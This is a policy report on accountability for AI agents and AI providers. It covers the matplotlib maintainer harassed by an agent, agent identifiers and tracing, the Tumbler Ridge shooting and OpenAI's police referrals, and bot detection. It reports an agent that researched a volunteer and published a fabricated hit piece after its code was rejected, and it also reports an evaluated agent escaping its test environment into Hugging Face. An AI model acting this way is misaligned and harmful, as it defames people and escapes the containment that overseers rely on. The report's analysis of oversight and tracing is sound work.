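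When an attacker does use a private model, the organisation under attack may be the only one able to notice. The attack still has to reach the organisation's network, where security software can look for it whichever model the attacker uses. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that defenders greatly outnumber attackers and can use the same kind of automation to find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. He cited CodeMender, a Google project that uses AI to repair software.

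Google and Anthropic sell AI, so they have an interest in arguing that the answer to AI attacks is more AI. The argument is still a good one for organisations that can act on it, because the owner of a network can inspect it more thoroughly than an outsider can. But Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, told the same hearing that most organisations were falling further behind the speed of modern attacks. A terrorist group can attack a small hospital instead of Google, and the hospital's one overworked technician may take weeks to install a patch that AI wrote in minutes.

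## Agents whose operator is unknown and the proposals to identify them

An organisation that notices an AI agent in its network, or a person whom an agent harasses, may not know who sent it. Police then cannot arrest the operator, and the victim cannot ask the operator to switch the agent off. One of the best-documented examples began when a piece of code for drawing charts was rejected.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

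Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. By early 2026 he and the other maintainers were getting so many poor AI-written contributions that they required a person to take part in every code change and show that they understood it.

In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster on GitHub, where the project's contributors work. The proposal was clearly AI-generated, according to Willison (2026), and the account's profile had a row of crab and shrimp emoji that pointed to OpenClaw, free software for running agents on a personal computer that had come out about two weeks earlier. Shambaugh rejected the code because he had set the task aside for new programmers to learn from, and an agent would not learn from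 it.

The agent then went through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent wrote a long post claiming he had acted out of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. The post presented invented details as fact. The agent published it on its own blog and added a link in the discussion of the rejected code. It later posted an apology but left the original post online.

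About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw about the attack sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked to the agent's blog rather than to Shambaugh's account of events. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article about the case with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI had made up, and had to withdraw it. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared, because he knew at once that the author was a program and had already removed his personal information from companies that sell such data.

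This was harassment rather than terrorism, since nobody threatened violence and the only cause involved was the right of AI agents to contribute code. But a group that wanted to intimidate witnesses or election officials could use an agent in the same way, and its victims would have the same problem working out who was responsible.

### What is known about the operator

Shambaugh asked whoever had set up the agent to contact him, and asked other OpenClaw users to check what their agents had been doing. He could do little else, because nobody has to register to run OpenClaw. The agent had also used Moltbook, a platform for agents, but that required only an unverified account on X.

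Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. They called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, according to Shambaugh. They had given it its own accounts and kept it away from their personal data. They mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, such as an instruction to answer comments without asking first. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it went online. They also said that when the agent reported the bad reaction, they told it to "act more professional". They did not explain why they had left the agent running.

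The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not back down. It also included the line "Don't be an asshole" and contained no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

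Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. His best evidence was his finding that the GitHub account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software did the posting, but much weaker evidence that the agent acted without instructions, because the operator could have sent a message at any point in those hours. The operator's version of events is impossible to verify, and they had an obvious reason to play down their part.

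Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He found a few clues to the operator's identity but did not publish them because he did not want to start a witch hunt. He has called for rules that would make agents identifiable, make operators liable for what their agents do, and require platforms to enforce both.

### Identifying the agent and the person behind it

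Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and colleagues examined agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring in *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposed ways to link an agent to an accountable person, report incidents and undo an agent's actions.

An agent identifier marks an action as the work of an agent. It could be a watermark on a picture or a line of machine-readable data in a request to a website. It may show only that an AI was involved, or it may point to a particular agent and to a description of its model, its tools and the people responsible for it.

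The simplest kind of identifier would have made no difference to Shambaugh, who already knew he was dealing with an agent. A specific identifier would have helped more, because GitHub could have used it to find out which company to contact about the agent. It could also have linked the agent's activity on GitHub to its activity on other sites.

Identity binding goes further by checking who the operator is and then linking that identity to the agent. Chan and his co-authors compare this to a car's number plate, which everyone can see but only some people can use to look up the driver. A trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name and reveal it only for a good reason, such as a criminal investigation.

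This would probably have made the most difference to Shambaugh. The intermediary could have contacted the operator on the first day, so he would not have had to wait for the operator to come forward. It might also have prevented the attack. An operator who knew that people could trace the agent might have read its posts before they went online, or at least stopped telling it not to ask. If the operator's account is true, they were careless rather than malicious, and accountability works much better on careless people than on malicious ones.

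### Logs, monitoring, reports and rollbacks

Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs. They could have shown whether the operator asked for the attack, a question on which Shambaugh could only give odds. But the operator had switched between models from several providers, so no one company had a complete record. An investigator would have needed logs from each provider or from the operator's own machine, and those logs would have had to be kept long enough. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that one Google service for customers who did not want logs kept them for only 72 hours, and this operator took twice that long to come forward.

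Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen and can pause or block them, without requiring anyone to store the data. It works best when there is a clear rule to enforce, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending out passwords. An unpleasant blog post about a programmer breaks no rule of that kind. Shambaugh thinks ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if someone asked on their websites, so a provider's monitor might conceivably have caught the draft, but none seems to have done so.

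Shambaugh could report the incident only by writing about it publicly and hoping the right person would read it. A reporting system would give victims somewhere to send evidence. Chan and colleagues think this would be especially useful for agents that people run on their own computers, which no provider can monitor. But the public databases of AI incidents that existed when they wrote did not oblige any company or government to respond. A report about an anonymous agent may contain too little information to investigate, so reporting is of limited use without identifiers. Agents could also flood the system with false reports.

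Rollbacks undo what an agent has done. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments and platforms take down posts, so whoever hosted the agent's blog could have removed the attack quickly. This would have limited its audience, though it would not have changed the minds of people who had read it. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account because he wanted a public record. Hiding such a post from the public while keeping a copy would serve both purposes. Rollbacks also create moral hazard, since operators may supervise their agents less if they expect someone else to undo the harm.

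### Tracing an agent that nobody registered

Large organisations, like individuals, have difficulty identifying an agent's operator. In 2026 an agent that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from its closed test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but could not tell from the traffic which company to contact. OpenAI had separately noticed something odd in its evaluation, and the cause became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

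*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show that the evidence is split between the victim and the provider. The victim sees what the agent does but not the account behind it, while the provider has records of the account but does not know which of its customers' sessions caused the harm.

One proposal is to put a marker in text the agent will read. Suppose an agent is sending abusive messages to a company's help desk. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts an unusual reference number in a reply. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the number appears in the model provider's logs. The authorised body then asks the provider to search the logs from the few minutes in which the agent read the message, and the provider finds the account. If the operator may try to remove markers, the marker can instead be a distinctive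 combination of subject and style, which the agent cannot discard without losing information it needs for its task. In tests, simple markers identified the right session almost every time when nobody tried to remove them, and markers based on subject and style still worked well when someone did.

This might well have worked on MJ Rathbun, which was reading and answering comments on GitHub. The operator's habit of switching providers would have meant asking more companies, but a match at any one would have led to an account. Switching providers therefore protects an operator better against monitoring than against tracing.

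The method does not work on models that operators run themselves. It also identifies an account, which may not belong to the culprit. The French-speaking hacktivist used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so a trace would have led to those customers first. Still, the method does not require anyone to register in advance, and it would trace a terrorist who used a commercial model under a false name at least to the account and its payments.

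### What exists in late 2026

Companies have working technology for proving which program is connecting to a network, but much less for showing on whose behalf it acts. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed the main standards in April and found none that covered the whole life of an agent. OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons, lets a person give one program limited access to an account. It works poorly when that program passes part of the job to a second agent, and the second to a third. The Model Context Protocol, which many developers use to connect models to tools, omits identity by design. A draft from an individual contributor to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, still had unfinished sections on security. The US standards agency NIST had published a concept paper but no instructions for putting it into practice.

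Many organisations do not use the available ways of identifying agents. According to Otsuka and colleagues, only about 22 percent treat agents as having their own identities, while about 46 percent run them on shared access keys. If five agents share a key, the log shows that one of them deleted a file but not which one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature than the tools for identifying them.

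Platforms' rules vary. Matplotlib insists on human involvement, whereas Moltbook welcomed agents and checked almost nothing.

No law in the EU or the United States generally requires people to register the agents they run. The EU's AI Act requires providers to register certain high-risk systems, such as some for use in education or the courts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that this probably misses most agents, and that the register does not link an entry to what the system does once it is running. The duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). The Act separately requires that people be told they are dealing with AI, but not whose AI it is.

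Estonia's government has drafted a more direct scheme, in which a person could register an "agent code" so that authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting. At first, each person could register one agent and companies could register none. Experts have warned that the scheme could create security risks and fail to achieve its aims, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

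The United States has no federal law on AI identity. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner was preparing a bill on AI agents, as PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) reported. The bill would create a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026).

Legal scholars have gone further and proposed registering agents. Kevin Werbach's proposal has several levels of registration, modelled on company law, and the basic level gives each agent a unique identifier. *How to Count AIs* (2026) would require registration for any agent that takes economically significant actions, with civil and criminal penalties for false credentials. This requirement might not have covered MJ Rathbun, which was offering free code to volunteers.

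### Why registration may not catch terrorists

The most obvious objection is that malicious operators will not register, just as a ban on unsolicited messages will not deter a terrorist recruiter. Chan and colleagues accept that voluntary standards might not reveal malicious use, and that someone could build and run an agent to evade the authorities. Registration would therefore be most useful for finding careless operators. This has some value because careless operators do real harm and investigators waste time on them, but it is a weak argument for registration as a counterterrorism measure.

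Criminals can also steal identifiers, as they steal number plates. The police may then question the registered owner while the real operator remains active. An identifier can also help an attacker choose an agent worth hijacking, such as one that handles a company's payments.

Certification can attract untrustworthy applicants. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often failed to check them, and a 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. A listing on a registry of trusted agents could be very useful to a front organisation for a violent group.

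Logs also raise a privacy problem. An agent that reads someone's mail, books their travel and pays their bills leaves a detailed record of their life, and of other people's lives too. The log of the agent that organised the playground meeting would contain the neighbours' replies, including anything they wrote about their health or their children to explain why they could not come. Governments could use such records to watch dissidents, and thieves could use them for blackmail. Chan and his co-authors suggest keeping detailed records only for riskier activities, and requiring investigators to show a compelling need before they see anyone's name. These limits are sensible, but they depend on governments and companies respecting them.

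Registries also concentrate power. If websites accept only agents from certified companies, those companies can raise prices or collect more data, and their customers will have no alternative. A non-profit could keep the market open by issuing free identifiers, as Let's Encrypt does with security certificates for websites. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, and an identifier that easy to get would do little to identify the person behind the agent.

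### Refusing agents without identification

Registration becomes more useful against terrorists if services refuse or restrict agents that have no identifier. A bank could decline payments from these agents, and a messaging platform could let them write to only a handful of strangers a day, while allowing identified agents hundreds. *How to Count AIs* proposes requiring businesses to check agents' credentials, and suggests that those that fail to do so could share liability for the harm. A malicious operator would then have to register, steal an identifier or do without the service. Restricting unidentified agents is the strongest reply to the first objection because it does not depend on the terrorist's cooperation.

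Refusing unidentified agents depends on many services acting together. Matplotlib refused one, and the agent responded by publishing its attack elsewhere. The approach is useless against an agent that breaks into a network, because the agent does not request access. It would be most effective against activities that need a legitimate service's help, such as moving money or contacting large numbers of people.

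The harder problem is that an agent can pretend to be a person. *How to Count AIs* stresses that people acting for themselves would face no new checks, but agents could easily evade the rule by posing as people unless services can tell the two apart. Tests for this are unreliable, and agents are getting better at using websites made for people. A service determined to keep out unidentified agents would eventually have to ask its users to prove that they were human, and many services would do this by asking for identity documents.

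Identifying agents' operators would take away many people's anonymity, as linking social media accounts to real people would. An employee who wanted to report a crime at work might stay silent if they had to show a passport first, even if the service promised to keep it secret. Schemes that confirm a user is a real person without revealing which one would preserve more anonymity, but they would also make it harder to find someone who misused them.

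Services can limit the loss of anonymity by asking for identification only where the risk is high. Banks already check who their customers are, so requiring the same of agents that make payments would take little anonymity from anyone. Services could also reasonably check agents that send messages to thousands of strangers. But publishing a blog post, as MJ Rathbun did, is not risky enough to justify a check. A rule strict enough to have stopped that post would also have applied to anyone who wanted to write anonymously, so people in Shambaugh's position will probably have to rely more on tracing the agent afterwards and getting the post taken down.

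## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the decision not to call the police

When a provider's own customer writes something alarming, the provider knows which account to look at but must decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI faced this decision in June 2025, after its software flagged a ChatGPT account. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school.

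The case concerns a person's conversations with a chatbot, not the use of a bot or an AI agent. The shooting does not appear to have been terrorism either. British Columbia's lawsuit calls it a mass shooting, and OpenAI's account mentions no political, religious or ideological aim, which terrorism normally involves. But a provider would probably handle a terrorist's conversations in much the same way, with software flagging them and a reviewer having to judge from the text whether the writer was dangerous. Extremists have already used chatbots in plots, so providers will face this decision again.

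### What OpenAI has confirmed

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence on 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers had questioned it. She confirmed that an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI concluded that the user had broken the rules, but that the conversations did not show "credible and imminent planning", which was then its threshold for a referral.

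The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT. OpenAI's system for spotting banned people who open new accounts missed a second account belonging to the same person. The company found it only after the shooter's name became public, and then reported it to the police. This suggests that OpenAI may already have had the information it needed to connect the two accounts.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it discovered the account today. The company had relaxed its criteria "several months ago", which seems to have been after the ban but before the shooting. She did not mention whether OpenAI had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. Rechecking the most serious of those bans would have been an obvious precaution and might have given the police some warning.

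### What the families and the province allege

The shooter also died, so there will be no criminal trial of the attacker. The remaining facts are more likely to come out in the lawsuits that victims' families, survivors, the province and the school district have filed against OpenAI in California. There were 41 lawsuits by November, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026).

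The most serious allegation comes from the plaintiffs, who claim that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account thought the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected the recommendation. O'Leary's letter mentions no disagreement, but it does not rule one out, because a company can reach a conclusion that some of its reviewers oppose. Concern among staff may also have been wider. *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (AI Law Wiki, 2026) cites a May 2026 Wall Street Journal report about employees who raised alarms over unreported threats.

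The Government of British Columbia (2026) has referred to "explicit, flagged threats" in the conversations, whereas OpenAI says only that it saw no credible and imminent planning. Both descriptions could be true, since someone can threaten violence explicitly without a plan to carry it out.

Outsiders have not been able to check, because OpenAI has kept the conversations private. The province's attorney general said that the company had refused to share them with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI's policy is to give governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety, so the refusal may have followed its usual practice. But the company also had an obvious interest in keeping damaging evidence out of a lawsuit.

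This may soon change, because a California judge has ordered the release of the conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), published on 5 December. The thousands of messages should show how specific the threats were, but not what the reviewers recommended or why anyone overruled them. The plaintiffs would need OpenAI's internal records or its employees' testimony to learn that.

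According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026), the province also asserts that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting. That is possible, since officers might have visited the user, looked for weapons or involved a doctor. But almost eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and nobody can know whether the effect of a visit in June would have lasted until February.

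### Why the threshold was hard to meet

Suppose three people write to a chatbot about violence at a workplace. The first says he will go there on Friday with his brother's gun. The second writes every night for a week about how much he wants to hurt his former colleagues, but never mentions a weapon or a date. The third asks for help with a crime novel.

A threshold of "credible and imminent planning" clearly covers the first person and excludes the novelist. The second person is harder to judge because he might only be venting, or he might have made his plans somewhere else. A reviewer who looks for a target, a means and a time will find only the target and will probably not call the police.

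OpenAI has since changed its criteria to cover people like him. According to O'Leary, a user can now meet them without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. The company's current wording also refers to an "imminent and credible risk" rather than planning, which is a real change because a person can be a risk without having described a plan.

OpenAI's standard for referring accounts to police still includes the word "imminent", although the Tumbler Ridge attack came almost eight months after OpenAI banned the shooter's account. If OpenAI would now refer the same account, as O'Leary says, its reviewers must be reading the word quite loosely. For the most serious cases, it would be clearer to drop the word and ask whether the person is likely to hurt someone if nobody intervenes.

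The software correctly flagged someone who later killed people. The failure came afterwards, when OpenAI decided not to call the police. More sensitive software would not have helped, except perhaps by finding the second account.

It is harder to say whether the decision was unreasonable at the time. Everyone now reads the conversations knowing what happened, but the reviewers did not know what would happen. If they had seen 5,000 similar conversations that year and none of the other users hurt anyone, the decision would look much more defensible than if they had seen five. OpenAI has not published that number. The alleged recommendation by two employees to call the police matters because they did not know the outcome either. But it would help to know how often staff made the same recommendation about people who turned out to be harmless.

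A ban without a referral is an awkward compromise, because the user finds out that the company has noticed but nobody who could help the user or protect other people does. It can also make the user harder to watch, as the second account showed. A ban may be enough for someone trying to get a chatbot to write spam, but losing access to ChatGPT is a minor inconvenience to someone who may be planning to kill people.

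### How OpenAI reviews threats now

The commitments in O'Leary's letter were all voluntary. She promised to keep improving the referral criteria with the Canadian government and outside experts, and to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. She also promised better detection of banned users who return, periodic checks on how sensitive the automated systems are, and more referrals of distressed users to local helplines.

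OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Software first checks what users write and how they behave for signs of trouble, using classifiers, AI models that reason about a conversation, lists of blocked terms and hash matching. Trained reviewers then assess whatever the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They have limited access to personal information.

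A reviewer can dismiss the case, find that the user broke the rules, or send it for a closer look. If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI tries to close the person's other accounts too. The user can appeal. A small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm get a more detailed investigation, in which staff assess the risk against what OpenAI calls "structured criteria". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

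It is sensible to have software flag conversations before people review them, because software can read far more conversations than people can, and people are better at recognising fiction or a bad joke. But OpenAI was already using much the same sequence in June 2025, when the software flagged the account and people reviewed it. The improvement therefore depends mostly on the new criteria and on who decides when reviewers disagree. OpenAI has not explained who decides. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the company for revealing so little about how the system works.

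OpenAI has also added steps that fall short of calling the police. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to their child's receive an alert if the company closes the child's account over violence. On 30 October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that the company might temporarily suspend the account if this happened repeatedly. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons, even if nothing suggests that they are violent.

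Alerting a parent can be a good alternative to calling the police when a teenager's messages are worrying but not clearly dangerous. A parent knows the child and can look in the bedroom, and a false alarm leads to an unpleasant conversation instead of an arrest. This will not help if the user is an adult, has not linked an account or is afraid of the parent.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

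In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or more than two a day. It claimed the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots.

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI also did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how many users or conversations they came from. The number therefore cannot show whether OpenAI has become more willing to call the police since Tumbler Ridge. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company also gave no count of banned accounts.

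The missing figures on flags and reviews matter most. If reviewers examined 400 serious cases and referred 200, the police are seeing half of what worries OpenAI. If they examined 40,000, the police are seeing one in 200, and any mistakes are more likely to be among the cases that nobody referred. (Dangerous users are so rare that even a good detector will flag many harmless people.)

OpenAI publishes more about government requests for user data than about its own reviewers' decisions. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, it received 794 requests in the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests. In the second half of 2025 it received 309, including 10 emergency requests, and disclosed data in only one of those 10 cases. If the third quarter of 2026 was typical, OpenAI now contacts the police about dangerous users far more often than the police contact it in an emergency.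 Its reviewers' decisions have therefore become more important than its answers to officials.

The same page gives an exact figure of 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation in six months. American law requires companies to report such material to a national centre when they find it. There is no comparable central system for threats of violence.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and another every six months. It has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to any particular figures. The most useful data would be the number of accounts at each stage, from first flag to police referral, and what the police later found. The public learned about the Tumbler Ridge case, which OpenAI chose not to refer, only because people died. OpenAI could therefore also ask independent experts to review a random sample of the serious cases it chose not to refer.

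### The duty to warn

On 21 September 2026 British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California. They want to recover public money spent on policing, health care, support for victims and a replacement school, but have not named a sum. When the province sued tobacco and opioid companies, it had passed laws specifically for the purpose. This time it is relying on ordinary California law, as Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, explains. (Sharma discloses that he researched his analysis with Claude, which a competitor of OpenAI makes.)

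The main claim rests on a case about a therapist. In 1969 a student at the University of California told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the student, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later.

People generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from somebody else. But in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist who realises, or should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

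Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. McIntyre reports both arguments.

OpenAI is right that the court in *Tarasoff* relied on the therapist's professional relationship with the patient. That may not rule out a duty for OpenAI, because California's courts have recognised other special relationships, such as that between a university and its students in class. The better argument for extending the duty is that OpenAI had trained people whose job was to decide whether this user was dangerous. Unlike a telephone company, which doesn't know what its customers discuss, OpenAI had read the messages, understood that they might signal violence and considered calling the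 police.

There are also good arguments against extending therapists' duty to warn to AI companies. A therapist sees a limited number of patients, knows their history and can ask another question. A reviewer at OpenAI has a transcript from one of hundreds of millions of users and cannot tell whether the person has a gun or has ever hurt anyone. The duty is also a narrow exception to strong professional rules about privacy, whereas the privacy of chatbot users depends largely on the company's policies.

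The plaintiffs may also have to show whom the shooter threatened. In a 1980 case, *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court found that a county had no duty to warn local parents or the police before it released a youth who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood. *Thompson* will be a serious obstacle if the shooter's messages were about violence in general, but easier to distinguish if they named the school or someone in it.

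I think the strongest practical objection concerns incentives.

If a company becomes liable because its staff read a worrying conversation, it can reduce its liability by having them read fewer conversations. A court could remove this incentive by also holding companies responsible for threats they should have noticed, but then every provider would have a legal reason to search its customers' conversations more thoroughly.

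The province makes seven other claims. It alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly. This claim may be easier to fit to the facts than a therapist's duty, but Sharma notes that the province may have to show that the authorities or the public relied on the company's promise. The province also alleges that OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had already banned for violent misuse, a claim that depends on the second account. Finally, it accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, which is much harder to prove because it requires actual knowledge and intent.

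OpenAI also argues that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers chatbot conversations as it covers books and video games. This argument is most relevant to claims about what ChatGPT wrote. It seems less relevant to the claim about not calling the police, which concerns what OpenAI's staff did after reading the messages.

OpenAI first argued that the lawsuits belonged in British Columbia. The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone involved in the review worked in California, and that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules some families could recover little more than funeral costs. On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. The allegations remain unproven. When the province sued, no court had applied the *Tarasoff* duty to an AI company.

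### A law that requires companies to report threats

Lawsuits can compensate people after an attack, but they are a slow way to establish when companies should call the police. British Columbia's attorney general has written to federal ministers to propose changes to Canada's Criminal Code that would ensure "a pathway to human accountability for AI's actions", according to Sharma. That goal is broader than a duty to report. A law could punish an executive after a death without requiring a reviewer to call the police beforehand, or vice versa.

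Canada already has a model for a reporting duty. Since 2011 it has required internet services to report child sexual abuse material they come across, but not to search for it. A reviewer can usually recognise such material from the image alone, but needs to know who wrote a threat and why in order to understand it.

The European Union has gone further with its Digital Services Act, which requires hosting services to inform the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The EU's regulation on terrorist content has a similar rule for content that involves an imminent threat to life. Both laws were written mainly for services that store users' content, so it is less clear how far they apply to a private conversation with a chatbot.

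A Canadian law would need to define the threshold for reporting, set a deadline and name a police unit to receive reports. It would also need to avoid penalising only failures to report. If a company risks a large fine for not reporting someone and nothing for reporting an innocent person, it will report almost everyone, and the police will have to find the few dangerous people among many more reports. Critics of the EU's one-hour rule similarly fear that it will lead companies to delete too much.

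### When a company reports the wrong person

OpenAI offered two news reports as evidence that its referrals work. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused the farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. Rijo reports that OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

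If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But the farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty, and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer wrote and not ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could greatly change how his messages should be read, since "Yes, do that" means something different after a suggestion to buy a gun than after a suggestion to see a doctor. A company that reports a user should therefore give the police enough of the conversation to understand it, even though this reveals more about the user. The farmer's detention began in June, so his case cannot be one of the third-quarter referrals that OpenAI was counting.

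Other providers also report users to the police. In October 2026, police in Florida arrested someone after a referral by Anthropic. An arrest shows that the police took a referral seriously, but not that the person would have hurt anyone. Even a conviction may be for making a threat, which doesn't show that the person would have carried it out. This makes prevented attacks hard to count, and companies should be careful about claiming them.

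A mistaken referral can have severe consequences. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, who may react badly. A referral can also go to another country, as the Brazilian one did, and some governments would treat a joke about the president as a violent threat. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI's description of its process mentions no way to challenge a referral, and a person may not learn about one until the police arrive.

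Referrals also let the police see private conversations that they might otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. This is easy to justify when someone's life is in danger, but harder as the threshold for referral falls. If a law in the United States forced companies to search everyone's conversations, courts might treat the companies as agents of the government and exclude evidence they had found without a warrant.

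Some people will stop confiding in chatbots if they think the police may read what they write. A few of them might be planning violence and would move to a model on their own computer, which no provider can monitor. Others would be people with intrusive thoughts about hurting someone. Most of them will never act on those thoughts, and they may find a chatbot easier to talk to than a doctor. Losing those conversations would do harm even if the police never arrested an innocent person.

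OpenAI has not published its structured criteria or defined the warning signs its systems look for, so users cannot know what might lead to a referral. The company has some reason to withhold these details, since they would help a dangerous person stay just below the threshold. But it could explain the general standard with realistic examples, including cases it would not refer, and show the full criteria to independent auditors. The examples could assure novelists that writing about a murder will not get them reported to the police, without explaining how the software works.

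## How well automated systems and people detect harmful bots

OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter because of what the shooter had typed. A social network trying to stop a harmful bot also has to work out whether a program is running the account. Automation alone doesn't show that an account is dangerous. The residents' association's reminder bot is harmless, and plenty of people threaten violence without any automation.

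Detectors usually give each account a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the company acts. Many do very well in published tests but tend to do worse on new kinds of accounts.

### What gives a bot away

If someone sets up 200 accounts to praise an extremist group, the accounts will probably be new, with few followers and half-empty profiles. The operator can invent biographies but cannot change the platform's record of when each account opened.

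Timing is another clue, because people sleep and get distracted, while a simple bot may post every 15 minutes all night. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which describes a detector for accounts run by language models, measures regularity partly by compressing an account's sequence of actions, the way software makes a zip file. A repetitive sequence (post, repost, reply, post, repost, reply) shrinks much more than a person's varied activity.

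Some signs appear only when a detector compares accounts. A group of 200 bots, for example, may follow one another, share the same links and become active at the same moments. Football fans do this too during a match, so coordination is better evidence when other signs also suggest automation.

The last clue is the text of the posts. Older bots often repeated slogans, overused hashtags or wrote clumsily. A language model can remove most of these signs by writing 200 fluent posts that have no phrase in common, at almost no cost. People and automated systems can still check whether the accounts are new and whether they all post at once.

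### Botometer's false positives

Botometer, a tool that scored Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features, was for years the most popular bot detector in social science. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested it on 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. Many of the accounts should have been easy to classify, such as those of members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and bots that mostly identified themselves as bots.

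A common measure of a detector is its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Botometer's was 0.85. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then assumed that 15 percent of Twitter accounts were bots and applied a threshold from an earlier study. Even with that AUC, 41 percent of the accounts Botometer flagged would be human under these assumptions, and it would miss about 80 percent of the bots.

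Botometer did worse on German politicians. When the test combined them with the self-declared bots, 76 percent of the flagged accounts were human. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians wrongly flagged as bots and found that most had not been tweeting. Scores also varied over the three months, with 27 percent of the self-declared bots above the threshold on some days and below it on others.

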